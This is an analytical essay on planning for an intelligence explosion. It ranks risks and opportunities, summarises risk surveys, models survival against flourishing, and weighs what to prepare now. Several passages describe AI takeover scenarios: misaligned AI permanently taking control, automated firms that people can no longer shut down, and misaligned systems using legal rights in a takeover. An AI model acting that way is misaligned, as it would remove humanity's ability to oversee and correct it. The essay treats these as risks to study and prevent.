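Economic growth could have a similar effect without any violence. If AI replaced most labour, income would go mainly to the owners of land and capital, and other people could no longer work their way to influence. Economic gaps between countries might also widen. When growth keeps accelerating, the relative lead of a country that is six months ahead grows, even if its rival follows exactly the same path six months later.

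### Lock-in, digital minds and space

Lock-in happens when a distribution of power or a set of values becomes entrenched for a very long time. Regimes usually change as their supporters die or lose faith. AIs that support a regime need not do either, and a government could store and copy its values in them much as religions copy their scriptures. People might also alter their own minds, or their children's, to make certain beliefs almost impossible to give up. A world government could last especially long because it would have no rival states. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that such a government might come from conquest, but also from a sensible agreement to manage dangerous technology.

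Digital minds are a grand challenge because nobody knows what makes a being conscious. Companies will have commercial reasons to build AI companions that seem to have feelings, whether or not they do. They will also have reasons to train AI systems to deny having feelings, since welfare rules would make the systems less profitable. People could therefore mistreat enormous numbers of conscious beings, or give up a great deal to protect machines that feel nothing. Political rights are also a problem, because if every copy of an AI system had a vote, the system that copied itself fastest would win elections.

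A temporary lead on Earth could become a permanent one in space. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so industry in space could grow far larger than industry on Earth. A company or country could gain this advantage without attacking anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to Russia's growth between the mid-1500s and 1900, when better military technology helped it expand its territory fifty-fold. They also think star systems may be easier to defend than to attack. If so, the first settlers would keep whatever they claimed, although this is much more speculative than the case for industry near Earth.

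### Competition, reasoning and the unknown

Competition can reward the least careful participants. A country that skips safety tests may grow faster than one that runs them, and the careful country may then lower its standards to keep up. Blackmail can also reward recklessness, because a threat to release a plague is convincing only if it comes from a group reckless enough to carry it out. Better weapons would therefore give reckless groups more bargaining power. AI strategists could help any of these actors find loopholes, gather compromising information and play opponents against each other.

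AI could damage collective reasoning by making persuasive falsehoods easy to produce. People who know this might also stop listening to good arguments, which MacAskill and Moorhouse treat as a separate danger. During an intelligence explosion, AI systems might discover something that ought to change everyone's plans, such as a new way for a weapon to fail or strong evidence about machine consciousness. Leaders who had learned to distrust all AI arguments could ignore it.

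The last entry covers what nobody has thought of yet. In 1925, even someone trying hard to predict the next century would have missed many of its main challenges. Bostrom included "something unforeseen" in each of his four classes of existential risk in 2002. Such an entry doesn't help anyone choose a specific defence, but it is a reason to keep some money, staff and legal authority uncommitted.

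### Existential hope

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) defines terms for opportunities as well as risks. An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of the future, which is the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. An existential eucatastrophe (the prefix "eu-" means "good") is an event that makes expected value much higher than before. Existential hope is the chance of such an event.

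Suppose the future has an expected value of 100 units, and a totalitarian government then takes over the world. If the future under the regime is worth nothing, but people have a 10% chance of escaping and recovering everything, expected value falls to 10. Losing that chance would be a second catastrophe, reducing expected value to 0, while escaping would be a eucatastrophe, raising it to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest the origin of life as a real example of a eucatastrophe.

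*Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by Greaves, treats the eucatastrophe as the natural inverse of an existential catastrophe but also asks how useful the idea will be in practice. In *Existential risk and existential hope definitions*, a LessWrong discussion, a commenter worried that the idea could do harm. The commenter argued that when someone is about to create a powerful AI, people need to cooperate on an acceptable result, and they may not if each group pursues its own idea of a wonderful future. Another participant replied that people who attend only to risks can overlook strategies that would put them in a better position to face all of those risks. Both points seem right, and they favour opportunities that many groups can share.

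Shared abundance is the most obvious opportunity. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress to more than double average incomes, and robots could raise them much further. Great wealth might also make cooperation easier, because a secure share of a huge gain can be worth more to a country than a gamble on getting all of it. Richer societies have tended to spend more on safety, fight fewer wars and become more democratic. But those patterns come from slower growth in economies that needed workers, so they might not hold if incomes rose in a few years and most of the money went to the owners of machines.

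Longer healthy lives are another opportunity, though how important people consider them depends on their ethics. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that if a good future must include as many of the people now alive as possible, then a delay long enough for nearly all of them to die would itself be an existential disaster. If future lives count as much as present ones, the same delay matters far less. He did not try to settle the question. Longer lives would also have political effects, since some dictatorships end when the dictator dies.

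AI could improve collective reasoning by checking claims, exposing manipulation and making forecasts that people can later compare with events. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which people's belief in conspiracy theories fell by about a fifth after short conversations with GPT-4 and stayed lower for around two months. This shows that AI can change firmly held beliefs, but a system designed to mislead might be just as effective. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the overall effect to be positive, partly because they assume users will prefer honest systems. I think this is one of their weaker assumptions, because people often enjoy being agreed with.

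Enforceable agreements may be the most valuable opportunity for managing the transition itself. Countries often fail to reach a deal that would benefit all of them, because they cannot check that the others are complying or because negotiating would reveal their secrets. AI could help with both:

1. Each country gives its secret information to an AI negotiator.
2. The negotiators look for terms that both countries would prefer to having no deal.
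3. They report only the proposed terms and then erase everything else.
4. If the countries accept, monitoring systems check compliance without exposing unrelated information.

Nearly every major country would probably prefer a world without biological weapons, but a ban is hard to verify. Technology that solved this problem could also make commitments too hard to undo. Two governments might sign a treaty that neither could leave, even if both came to regret it. A government could also make a threat that it couldn't withdraw.

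### A worked entry: surveillance and lie detection

AI surveillance that can help police find a bioterrorist can also help a dictator find dissidents. In his 2002 list, Bostrom describes surveillance keeping a repressive world government in power, while in his 2013 paper he mentions it among the possible defences against a weapon that anyone could make. The table shows how one map entry can include both the risk and the opportunity.

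| Technology | Mechanism | Who decides | When it arises | Reversibility | Upside | Downside | Links to other entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI surveillance | Software searches camera footage, messages and purchases for suspicious patterns | Governments, courts, and the companies that hold the data | Video surveillance by AI already exists; more complete systems could follow early in an explosion | Fairly easy while opponents can organise; very hard once the state can find them all | Stops bioterrorists and coup plotters; helps verify treaties | Lets a ruler identify and silence dissidents | Destructive technologies, concentration of power, lock-in, enforceable agreements |
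| AI lie detection | Software estimates from speech, behaviour or body signals whether someone is lying | Governments, courts and employers | Tests have begun; the date of a reliable version is unknown | Easy to stop a trial; harder once loyalty tests decide who gets power | Exposes plotters; lets leaders prove that they mean to keep a promise | Lets a ruler remove every disloyal official | Concentration of power, lock-in, collective reasoning, enforceable agreements |

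The table shows that nobody has to accept or reject the technology as a whole. Legislators can decide whom the state may monitor, who has to approve a search, and whether the same rules apply to presidents and generals. Coup plotters are often powerful people, so exempting the powerful would remove much of the system's benefit while leaving most of its danger.

A lie detector's errors would limit its use in democracies more than in dictatorships. Suppose a detector is right 99% of the time and a government tests 100 million people to find 100 terrorists. It would catch about 99 of them and wrongly accuse about a million innocent people. A government that respects the law could hardly investigate them all, but a dictator might jail them. If the government tested only 1,000 people with access to dangerous pathogens, it would wrongly accuse about ten. An imperfect detector is therefore most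 useful to a democracy in narrow, high-risk settings, while a dictator could use it on everyone.

The risk also depends on the order of events. If a country sets limits on surveillance before it automates its army and police, officials can still refuse to carry out an illegal search. If automation comes first, the limits may depend entirely on the person giving the orders.

### Where maps go wrong

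Counting a danger twice makes it look larger than it is. Bostrom's 2002 list puts badly programmed superintelligence under both "bangs" and "shrieks", because it could kill everyone or trap them in a poor future. Both entries are reasonable, but a planner who assigned each the full probability of losing control and added them up would count the same event twice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* reduces this problem by separating the causes of a catastrophe from its three endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. Even the endpoints can overlap, since people might lose control of their future first and die out later. Other entries exclude each other, since a dictator can't hold all the power in a world that AI has already taken over.

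A map can also leave out important connections between its entries. Ten entries make 45 pairs, too many to study closely, so it makes sense to start with pairs where a remedy for one problem could worsen the other. Rights for digital minds, for example, would protect AI systems that might be conscious, but could also give misaligned systems money and legal freedom to use in a takeover. Yet a system that could use those rights to pursue its goals openly would have less reason to deceive people. Concern for AI welfare might also rule out some methods of testing and control. Judging these effects requires studying digital rights and AI takeover together.

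Slow losses are easy to miss because they have no obvious starting point. Critch and Russell describe one in their story of a "production web". Companies let AI take over management because it is faster and cheaper, and firms that keep human managers go out of business. At first, most people become better off. The automated companies then start trading mainly with each other, until mines, factories, builders and transport firms can keep going without human help. By the time people realise that these companies are using up farmland, water and even oxygen, society depends on them too much to shut them down.

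Handing work to AI doesn't make this outcome inevitable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people may keep the power to overrule the systems, replace them or change the arrangement. A planner can look for signs that this power is disappearing, such as a hospital or electricity company that can no longer operate without its AI.

Opportunities often appear only as the absence of a danger. Hendrycks and colleagues end their discussion of each risk with an ideal vision of a world that has dealt with it. Bostrom's definitions cover missed opportunities in principle, because failing to reach a far better future can count as a catastrophe. In practice, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe, people find it easier to think about events than about things that never happened. A planner who lists only the dangers of atomically precise manufacturing will find a permanent ban attractive, but one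 who also lists the diseases it might cure may prefer a temporary ban with an exception for medical research.

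## Ranking the entries

Planners can rank the grand challenges by expected loss, by how much good extra work would do, or by how well a measure holds up across different futures. These methods need different information and can rank the same entries differently.

### Expected loss

Expected loss is the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by its size. A planner can rank entries by it in four steps:

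1. Define the outcome and a date, such as "misaligned AI permanently takes control from people before 2100".
2. Estimate the probability of that outcome.
3. Estimate how much would be lost, using the same unit for every entry. The unit could be human lives, or the share of the future's attainable value.
4. Multiply the two numbers and sort the entries by the result.

A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, compared with 5,000 for a 50% chance of an accident that kills 10,000. The list can include opportunities too if the planner counts a missed opportunity as a loss.

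This method measures the size of a problem but not whether anyone can do anything about it. If the Sun were about to explode, the expected loss would be enormous, but no amount of spending would reduce it.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

A planner with money to spend needs to know what the next dollar would achieve. The test of scale, tractability and neglectedness estimates this by multiplying three quantities:

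gain per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness

Scale is the gain from solving the whole problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that a 1% increase in spending would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra dollar increases current spending, so it is high when few people work on the problem.

Suppose solving problem A would add 10 percentage points to the expected value of the future, while solving problem B would add 2. The world spends $1 billion a year on A and $10 million on B. Each 1% increase in spending solves 0.2% of A or 0.1% of B. An extra $1 million raises spending on A by 0.1%, which solves 0.02% of the problem and adds 0.002 points. The same money raises spending on B by 10%, which solves 1% of it and adds 0.02 points, ten times as much, even though B is the smaller problem.

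The planner needs an estimate of the problem's size, a figure for current spending, and a guess at how progress responds to money. The guess is usually the weakest input. The formula also works only for fairly small increases in spending, because later dollars tend to achieve less than earlier ones. And a problem may be neglected because capable people have looked at it and found nothing useful to do.

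### Robustness across scenarios

Robustness testing compares measures across several possible futures. The planner lists the measures and the scenarios, then scores each measure in each scenario. The scenarios don't need probabilities. Here are some illustrative scores out of 10, using three possible speeds of change:

| Measure | No explosion | Explosion over years | Explosion over months |
|---|---|---|---|
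| Create a new regulator | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Rehearse emergency powers | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Hire independent inspectors now | 7 | 7 | 5 |

One way to choose is by regret, the gap between a measure's score and the best score in the same scenario. The regulator's largest regret is 7, because it scores 1 in the fastest scenario, where emergency powers score 8. The largest regret is 5 for emergency powers and 3 for inspectors. Hiring inspectors is therefore the most robust choice, although in each scenario some other measure does at least as well.

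A planner can rank grand challenges in the same way, by scoring what early work on each would achieve at each speed. Its weakness is that an implausible scenario counts as much as a likely one, so whoever chooses the scenarios can largely determine which challenge ranks first.

### The probabilities available

The best-known estimates come from Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in ten from unaligned AI, one in thirty from engineered pandemics, one in a thousand from nuclear war, and one in six from all risks combined. He thought his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low.

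Larger groups have also made forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. It brought together experts on different risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a smaller follow-up project in 2023, in which the institute asked 11 people very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to find the sources of their disagreement.

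The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the group invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. The group asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

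| Estimate | Outcome and date | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Precipice*, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years | Toby Ord | 10% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Superforecasters and AI experts | Medians of 2.13% and 12% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI, by 2100 | 11 sceptics and 11 concerned experts | 0.12% and 20% |
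| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 1,321 AI researchers | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Same question | AI researchers, from a sample of 1,580 | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |

The answers behind these averages vary widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of answers to the 2023 question ran from 0% to 70%. In the 2024 survey, across three versions of the question combined, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of such an outcome and 26% gave at least 25%.

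### Why the estimates differ

Estimates differ partly because they cover different outcomes. A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity might leave the survivors free to rebuild, while permanent disempowerment might kill nobody. Time frames and conditions also vary. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, but only if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. His estimate doesn't contradict a lower one from somebody who expects governments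 to act.

Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change forecasts. In the 2024 survey, researchers asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a median date of 2042. Others, asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, gave a median date of 2098. The two questions sound similar, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

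Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people attending an event at Harvard, using a version of the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk, and the question added the condition that AI development would be "unimpeded".

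Surveys of experts have similar problems on a smaller scale. Researchers at the leading companies publish less than they used to, so AI Impacts probably reached too few of them. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American that many questions were written from the point of view of people who already believe in existential risk (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). About half of the experts in the 2022 tournament dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

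But better surveys would not remove all the disagreement. Participants in the tournament could argue with each other for months and earn money for accuracy, yet *The Extinction Tournament* notes that superforecasters and experts failed to converge on most risks. They even ranked the risks differently. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, while experts thought an AI catastrophe was 50% more likely than a nuclear one.

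Individuals are also unsure of their own answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) studied a newer panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Across all the panel's questions, about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a way to reduce the confusion by asking for the probability of a catastrophe under specific scenarios of AI progress. This helps to separate people who expect slow progress from people who expect fast but safe progress.

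### What an average is worth

The average of these estimates depends heavily on the method used. The 20% and 0.12% from the adversarial collaboration have an ordinary average of about 10% and a geometric mean (the square root of their product) of about 1.5%. A planner who thinks each group has an even chance of being right should use 10%, while one who sees both numbers as noisy measurements of the same thing might prefer the geometric mean. No survey can settle this choice, which changes the expected loss more than sixfold.

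Averages work best when people make independent errors that cancel out. Experts who read the same books and attend the same conferences may make the same errors. Kauk's study of 241 language models is an extreme example. Their median answer was 10%, and 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, apparently a much closer agreement than among people. But the models were probably trained on many of the same texts, including earlier surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, forecasters or experts. Kauk concludes that their answers are unlikely to be independent judgements, so a planner shouldn't give them the weight of 241 extra forecasters.

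Most of these averages also cover AI catastrophe as a whole, but a planner needs comparable figures for each entry. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to providing them. Its 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. The five they judged likely to cause the most severe harm by 2030 were concentration of power, dangerous AI capabilities, competition, weapons and cyberattacks, and false information. They also gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by then.

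However, a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe in that study. Humanity can recover from such a loss, so the results are little help in judging which risks threaten the long-term future.

Asking people what worries them produces another ranking. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents thought that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same about powerful AI with badly set goals. We can't infer from this that false information has the higher expected loss, because people can reasonably worry more about a likely, moderate harm than about an unlikely disaster, even if the disaster's expected loss is far greater.

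### Survival and flourishing

Most of these surveys cover the risk that humanity loses its future. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, also considers how good that future would be. He separates two ways of improving the long-term future, surviving and flourishing. Surviving means avoiding an event this century that destroys nearly all of the future's value, such as extinction or a takeover by misaligned AI. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the best future it could feasibly reach.

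Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) sets out the model:

expected value of the future = S × F

Suppose the probability of surviving, S, is 80% and the value of flourishing, F, is 10%. The expected value of the future is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, or 8% of the best feasible future. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill says these values of S and F are close to his own views.

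- Perfect survival would raise S to 1. The future would be worth 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, a gain of 0.02.
- Perfect flourishing would raise F to 1. The future would be worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, a gain of 0.72.

The second gain is 36 times as large. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every threat to survival, since 0.8 × 0.125 is also 0.10.

F is low because a surviving civilisation could be rich and peaceful but still get something very important wrong, for example by creating billions of conscious digital workers and treating them as property. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue elsewhere in the series that surviving humanity is likely to miss most of what it could achieve.

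The ratio of 36 compares complete solutions to the two problems, which nobody can provide. Small improvements are more relevant to a planner. An extra percentage point of survival adds 0.01 × F, or 0.001, while an extra point of flourishing adds 0.01 × S, or 0.008. With these inputs, a point of flourishing is therefore worth eight times as much as a point of survival. Work on survival is still the better choice if the same money buys more than eight times as many points.

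This makes tractability central. People already know some ways to make extinction less likely, such as better vaccines and security at AI companies. It is much less clear how anyone could make the distant future 1% better. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his view. His conclusion is much milder than the ratio of 36 suggests. He thinks flourishing is a larger and more neglected problem than extinction but probably a less tractable one, and that the two are "in the same ballpark of priority".

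The argument also depends on whether survivors could correct their mistakes. Extinction is permanent, but a living civilisation might abolish an injustice after a century or two. If there is an even chance that survivors will eventually repair everything they got wrong, F becomes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and a point of flourishing is worth only about 1.5 times as much as a point of survival. MacAskill's case is strongest if bad values or institutions could become locked in during the intelligence explosion.

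Finally, people measure value differently. An F of 10% makes sense only if the best feasible future is far better than a free, rich and peaceful one. Someone who thinks such a world would achieve 90% of what matters gets the opposite result. With S at 80% and F at 90%, perfect survival adds 0.18 and perfect flourishing adds only 0.08. In this model, solving survival is worth more than solving flourishing whenever F is higher than S. A planner who cares mainly about people alive today may reject the scale altogether, because it gives great weight to people who don't exist yet.

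### One list in two orders

The following example uses only illustrative numbers to rank AI takeover, an AI-assisted coup and bad rules for digital minds. It assumes that $100 million of extra work would solve 1% of the takeover problem, 3% of the coup problem and 2% of the digital minds problem. For each problem, the gain is the probability of the bad outcome, times the share of the future's value that outcome would destroy, times the share of the problem the work would solve.

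The two sets of assumptions differ only in how long the mistakes that people survive tend to last. Later generations can usually undo them under the first set, but under the second they tend to become permanent.

| Entry | Probability | Value lost if mistakes can be undone | Gain (percentage points) | Value lost if mistakes are permanent | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 10% | 100% | 0.10 | 100% | 0.10 |
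| AI-assisted coup | 5% | 40% | 0.06 | 90% | 0.135 |
| Bad rules for digital minds | 30% | 5% | 0.03 | 50% | 0.30 |

AI takeover ranks first when people can undo the other mistakes, but the order reverses completely when they can't. Digital minds rank above AI takeover once bad rules would destroy more than about 17% of the future's value.

Tractability also matters. A coup ranks above AI takeover in the second case only because the example assumes that the same money solves three times as large a share of the problem. AI takeover still has the larger expected loss, at 10% compared with 4.5%. Even with permanent mistakes, digital minds would rank below AI takeover if $100 million solved less than about 0.7% of the problem instead of 2%. That could easily be true, since nobody yet knows what good rules for digital minds would be.

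### How the entries affect each other

The table treats each entry separately, but an early failure can make later entries irrelevant. If misaligned AI takes over in 2030, it won't matter what rules people had planned for digital minds in 2035. If each problem can arise only when the earlier ones have been avoided, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.7), or about 40%, rather than the 45% you get by adding the three probabilities.

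The risk of AI takeover does not imply that planners should work only on takeover until they have solved it. A 10% chance of takeover reduces the value of work on digital minds by 10%, which is too little to change either order in the table. A 90% chance would reduce the value of work on later problems by 90%, and concentrating on takeover would then make much more sense. The "all or nothing" view that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* criticises is therefore more reasonable for somebody who thinks that takeover is very likely.

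Because the model multiplies S by F, a better future makes survival more valuable, and a higher chance of survival makes work on improving the future more valuable. So people who work on either have a reason to want the other to succeed. But some measures help one at the expense of the other. For example, a world government might prevent wars and engineered plagues but then lock in bad values for a million years.

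Other entries share a cause. Countries racing to develop AI are tempted to skip safety tests, which would make an AI takeover more likely. They might also give their leaders emergency control over AI, which would make a coup more likely. A planner who ranks these two risks separately may overlook an agreement that would reduce both.

Better collective reasoning could help with nearly everything, and MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend building AI tools for it before an explosion begins. In the example above, the three expected losses add up to 13.5% if people can undo mistakes, ignoring the small overlap. If $100 million spent on such tools reduced each loss by just 1%, the gain would be 0.135 percentage points, more than any single entry offers. If mistakes were permanent, the gain would be 0.295 points, a close second to work on digital minds. The 1% is a guess, though, and assumes the tools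 don't mislead their users.

### Are the probabilities too soft to use?

Critics can fairly object that the probabilities are opinions, since there are no past intelligence explosions from which to calculate how often they end badly. The estimates also change with the wording of the question and the people asked. Multiplying one opinion by another and then by an estimate of the whole future's value can make a guess look like a measurement. AI Impacts itself warned that nobody knows how accurate experts are on such questions. Superforecasters' track records don't help much, because they come from short-range questions, and forecasts for 2100 can't be checked yet.

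One reply is that leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the judgement. A government that spends nothing on preventing AI takeover is acting as if the risk were tiny or impossible to reduce. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) accepts that nobody has an objective probability of catastrophe, but argues that subjective estimates are still important for setting priorities. Writing these estimates down at least lets other people see where they disagree.

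It also helps to check whether a decision depends on the exact probability. Suppose a $10 billion programme would cut the risk of extinction from AI by one-hundredth. If the risk is 0.12%, as the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration estimated for a broader catastrophe, the programme would save an expected 96,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. That is about $104,000 per life, far less than the roughly $10 million that American regulators are willing to spend. On the concerned group's estimate of 20%, it would cost about $625 per life. Both groups should therefore agree to fund the programme if they agree that it would work. Their disagreement would then be about the size of the reduction, which engineers and auditors can study more easily than the probability of extinction.

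This reply works better for deciding whether to act than for ranking. Ord's estimate for AI is a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war, so AI would still rank higher even if the AI estimate were three times too high and the nuclear one three times too low. Errors of the same size could reverse the order of AI and engineered pandemics, because his estimate for AI is only about three times the one for pandemics. A planner should therefore treat entries with close scores as tied.

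In practice this means sorting the entries into a few groups and spreading money across the top group. Extra spending on one problem eventually achieves less, so even a correct ranking would not justify giving all the money to the top entry. More research could also improve the inputs, but surveys have mostly covered the probability of catastrophe. None of the surveys above covered how much of the future's value a coup or bad rules for digital minds would permanently destroy, although that input reversed the ranking in the example.

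## Deciding what to prepare now and what to leave to later AI

A planner with a ranked list still has to decide which entries need work before an intelligence explosion begins. Deferring a problem to later, more capable AI can avoid a lot of wasted effort, but some problems will cause harm before that AI exists, and others get harder to solve with every year of delay.

### The case for deferral

The case for leaving preparation to later AI rests on the "all or nothing" view, which holds that alignment is the only problem worth working on beforehand. On this view, the treaties and laws people prepare will make no difference if superintelligence is misaligned, and an aligned superintelligence can write better ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI risk, and Beth Barnes of METR for this view.

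The speed of future AI research strengthens this argument. Suppose 100 people spend five years designing rules for asteroid mining, a total of 500 person-years. If a company had the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers, as Chan and colleagues estimate for OpenAI, and could divide the work perfectly among them, they would finish in about 13 minutes. The 100 people could have spent those five years working on alignment instead.

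MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. They expect atomically precise manufacturing and technology for reshaping people's preferences to arrive late, so they would have a few people develop expertise now and leave most of the work for later. But the general argument assumes that no important decision comes before aligned superintelligence, and that whoever controls it will want to use it to solve everyone's problems.

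### When deferral fails

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several conditions under which waiting is a mistake. A planner can turn them into five questions:

1. Will the problem arrive before AI that can handle it? For example, AI may be able to disrupt public debate before anyone has AI that can protect it.
2. Are people setting precedents now? Governments are working out rules for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many drones countries build later.
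3. Does the solution take a long time? Treaties can take years to negotiate, and voters may choose the president who governs during the explosion years before it starts.
4. Is agreement easier before anyone knows who will win?
5. Would early work change when useful AI help arrives, how good it is, or who has it?

A numerical example shows why the fourth question matters. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning a race to superintelligence, China has a 20% chance, and the winner gets all of the world's resources. Suppose also that the value of a share to each country is the square root of its size, so the first fifth is worth much more than the last. The two countries could instead agree now to split the resources 80/20, whoever wins.

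| | Expected value without a deal | Value with a deal |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.8 × √1 = 0.80 | √0.8 ≈ 0.89 |
| China | 0.2 × √1 = 0.20 | √0.2 ≈ 0.45 |

Both countries gain from signing. But once the United States has won, keeping its promise would lower the value it gets from 1 to 0.89, so it would refuse the deal if it were first offered then.

The example depends on diminishing returns, and a leader who wants domination for its own sake might prefer to gamble. The winner must also be unable to break its promise, which MacAskill and Moorhouse concede is very hard to arrange. They hope AI could help, but the countries have to sign early, and the technology to enforce the deal may only arrive later.

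Answering yes to one of the five questions gives a planner a reason to look for early action, but it doesn't show that anyone has found an action that would work.

### Five cases

| Problem | Arrives before AI can handle it? | Precedents now? | Long lead time? | Easier to agree now? | Early work improves AI help? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug discovery | No | No | Only for trials and approval | No | Yes, through better data | Leave the search to AI; speed up approval |
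| Power grab using AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Prepare now |
| Space resource law | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes | A little | Set temporary limits now |
| Rights for digital minds | Possibly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Do research now; make rules that can be changed |
| Alignment research | Yes | A little | Yes | No | Yes | Start now; hand over in stages |

MacAskill and Moorhouse use drug discovery as an example of a problem to defer. If AI will soon find promising drugs much faster, then extra money for searching by hand helps only until that AI arrives. But new drugs also need approval, which can be slow for other reasons. In 2020, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that regulators have to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. Faster drug discovery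 would not shorten the notice period, so governments should change rules like this before that AI arrives.

Leaving a problem to later AI fails most clearly when the problem is a human power grab. It is easier for AI to help willing people who already have power than to take over by itself, so a human takeover may become possible before an AI takeover. If a human takeover succeeds, the people behind it will control the superintelligence that everyone else was counting on for help. Almost everyone in the United States might now support rules against such a takeover, but people who later expect to gain from one will resist them.

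Space mining will probably come late in an intelligence explosion, but the law governing it may be settled much sooner. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, so the next major agreement could last just as long. In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements by about 2027, though they based this mostly on correspondence with senior international civil servants. They suggest limits that would begin once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's, and a requirement for broad international consent to missions beyond the Solar System. Adopting the consent requirement early would let people with better AI advisers decide later who should own other star systems.

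Deciding what to prepare now is harder for digital minds, because lasting rules depend on philosophical questions that later AI might help to answer. Some limited protections could come earlier. One law could let a digital being permanently leave bad conditions and forbid its owner to restart a saved copy that had objected to them. Another could ban simulating living people without their consent. Legislators could pass both without agreeing on which systems are conscious. Giving digital beings property rights could also prevent serious injustice, but it would be harder to reverse if it turned out to be a mistake. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most important work for now is research into which rights would be desirable.

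Nobody can leave all of alignment to an aligned superintelligence, because someone has to align it first. Developers can, however, give parts of the work to weaker AI systems that exist earlier.

### What to build before the explosion

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends speeding up the development of three groups of AI tools. Forecasting and fact-checking tools would help people foresee problems. Negotiation and treaty-verification tools would help them agree on what to do. Other tools would target particular dangers, for example by automating alignment research or detecting new viruses early.

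Companies will build many of these tools anyway, so extra work might bring some of them forward by only a few weeks or months. This could still change the order in which dangers and defences arrive. Suppose AI that can design a pandemic virus arrives in June and a system that can detect an outbreak arrives in August. Speeding up the detection system by three months would have it running in May, before the AI arrives.

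Forethought suggests several ways to speed up a tool:

- Collect the data it needs. For a tool that helps leaders avoid serious mistakes, this could be a set of past decisions with the errors identified.
- Build a test that grades its performance, which gives developers something to train against.
- Persuade AI companies or governments to set aside computing power for it.
- Remove other obstacles, such as a confusing interface or poor privacy protection.

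One group can usually do this work without anyone else's permission, but delaying a dangerous application often requires many groups to agree. Forethought recommends that about 30% of people working on existential risk focus on such tools now, and thinks the share could later exceed half.

Building useful AI tools could speed up AI in general, though Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that some of them, such as negotiation tools, are peripheral to core AI progress. That argument is weaker for automated alignment research, because a system that can do it could probably also help build more powerful AI. Coordination tools could also help a small group take power.

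Governments also need to be able to use the tools. In March 2025, American and British civil servants doing sensitive work could not easily use the best AI models available to the public. Before a crisis, governments can change their purchasing rules, negotiate confidentiality agreements with AI companies and train staff. But leaders may still ignore good advice. They can already consult impartial experts, but they often choose advisers for personal loyalty or shared ideology instead.

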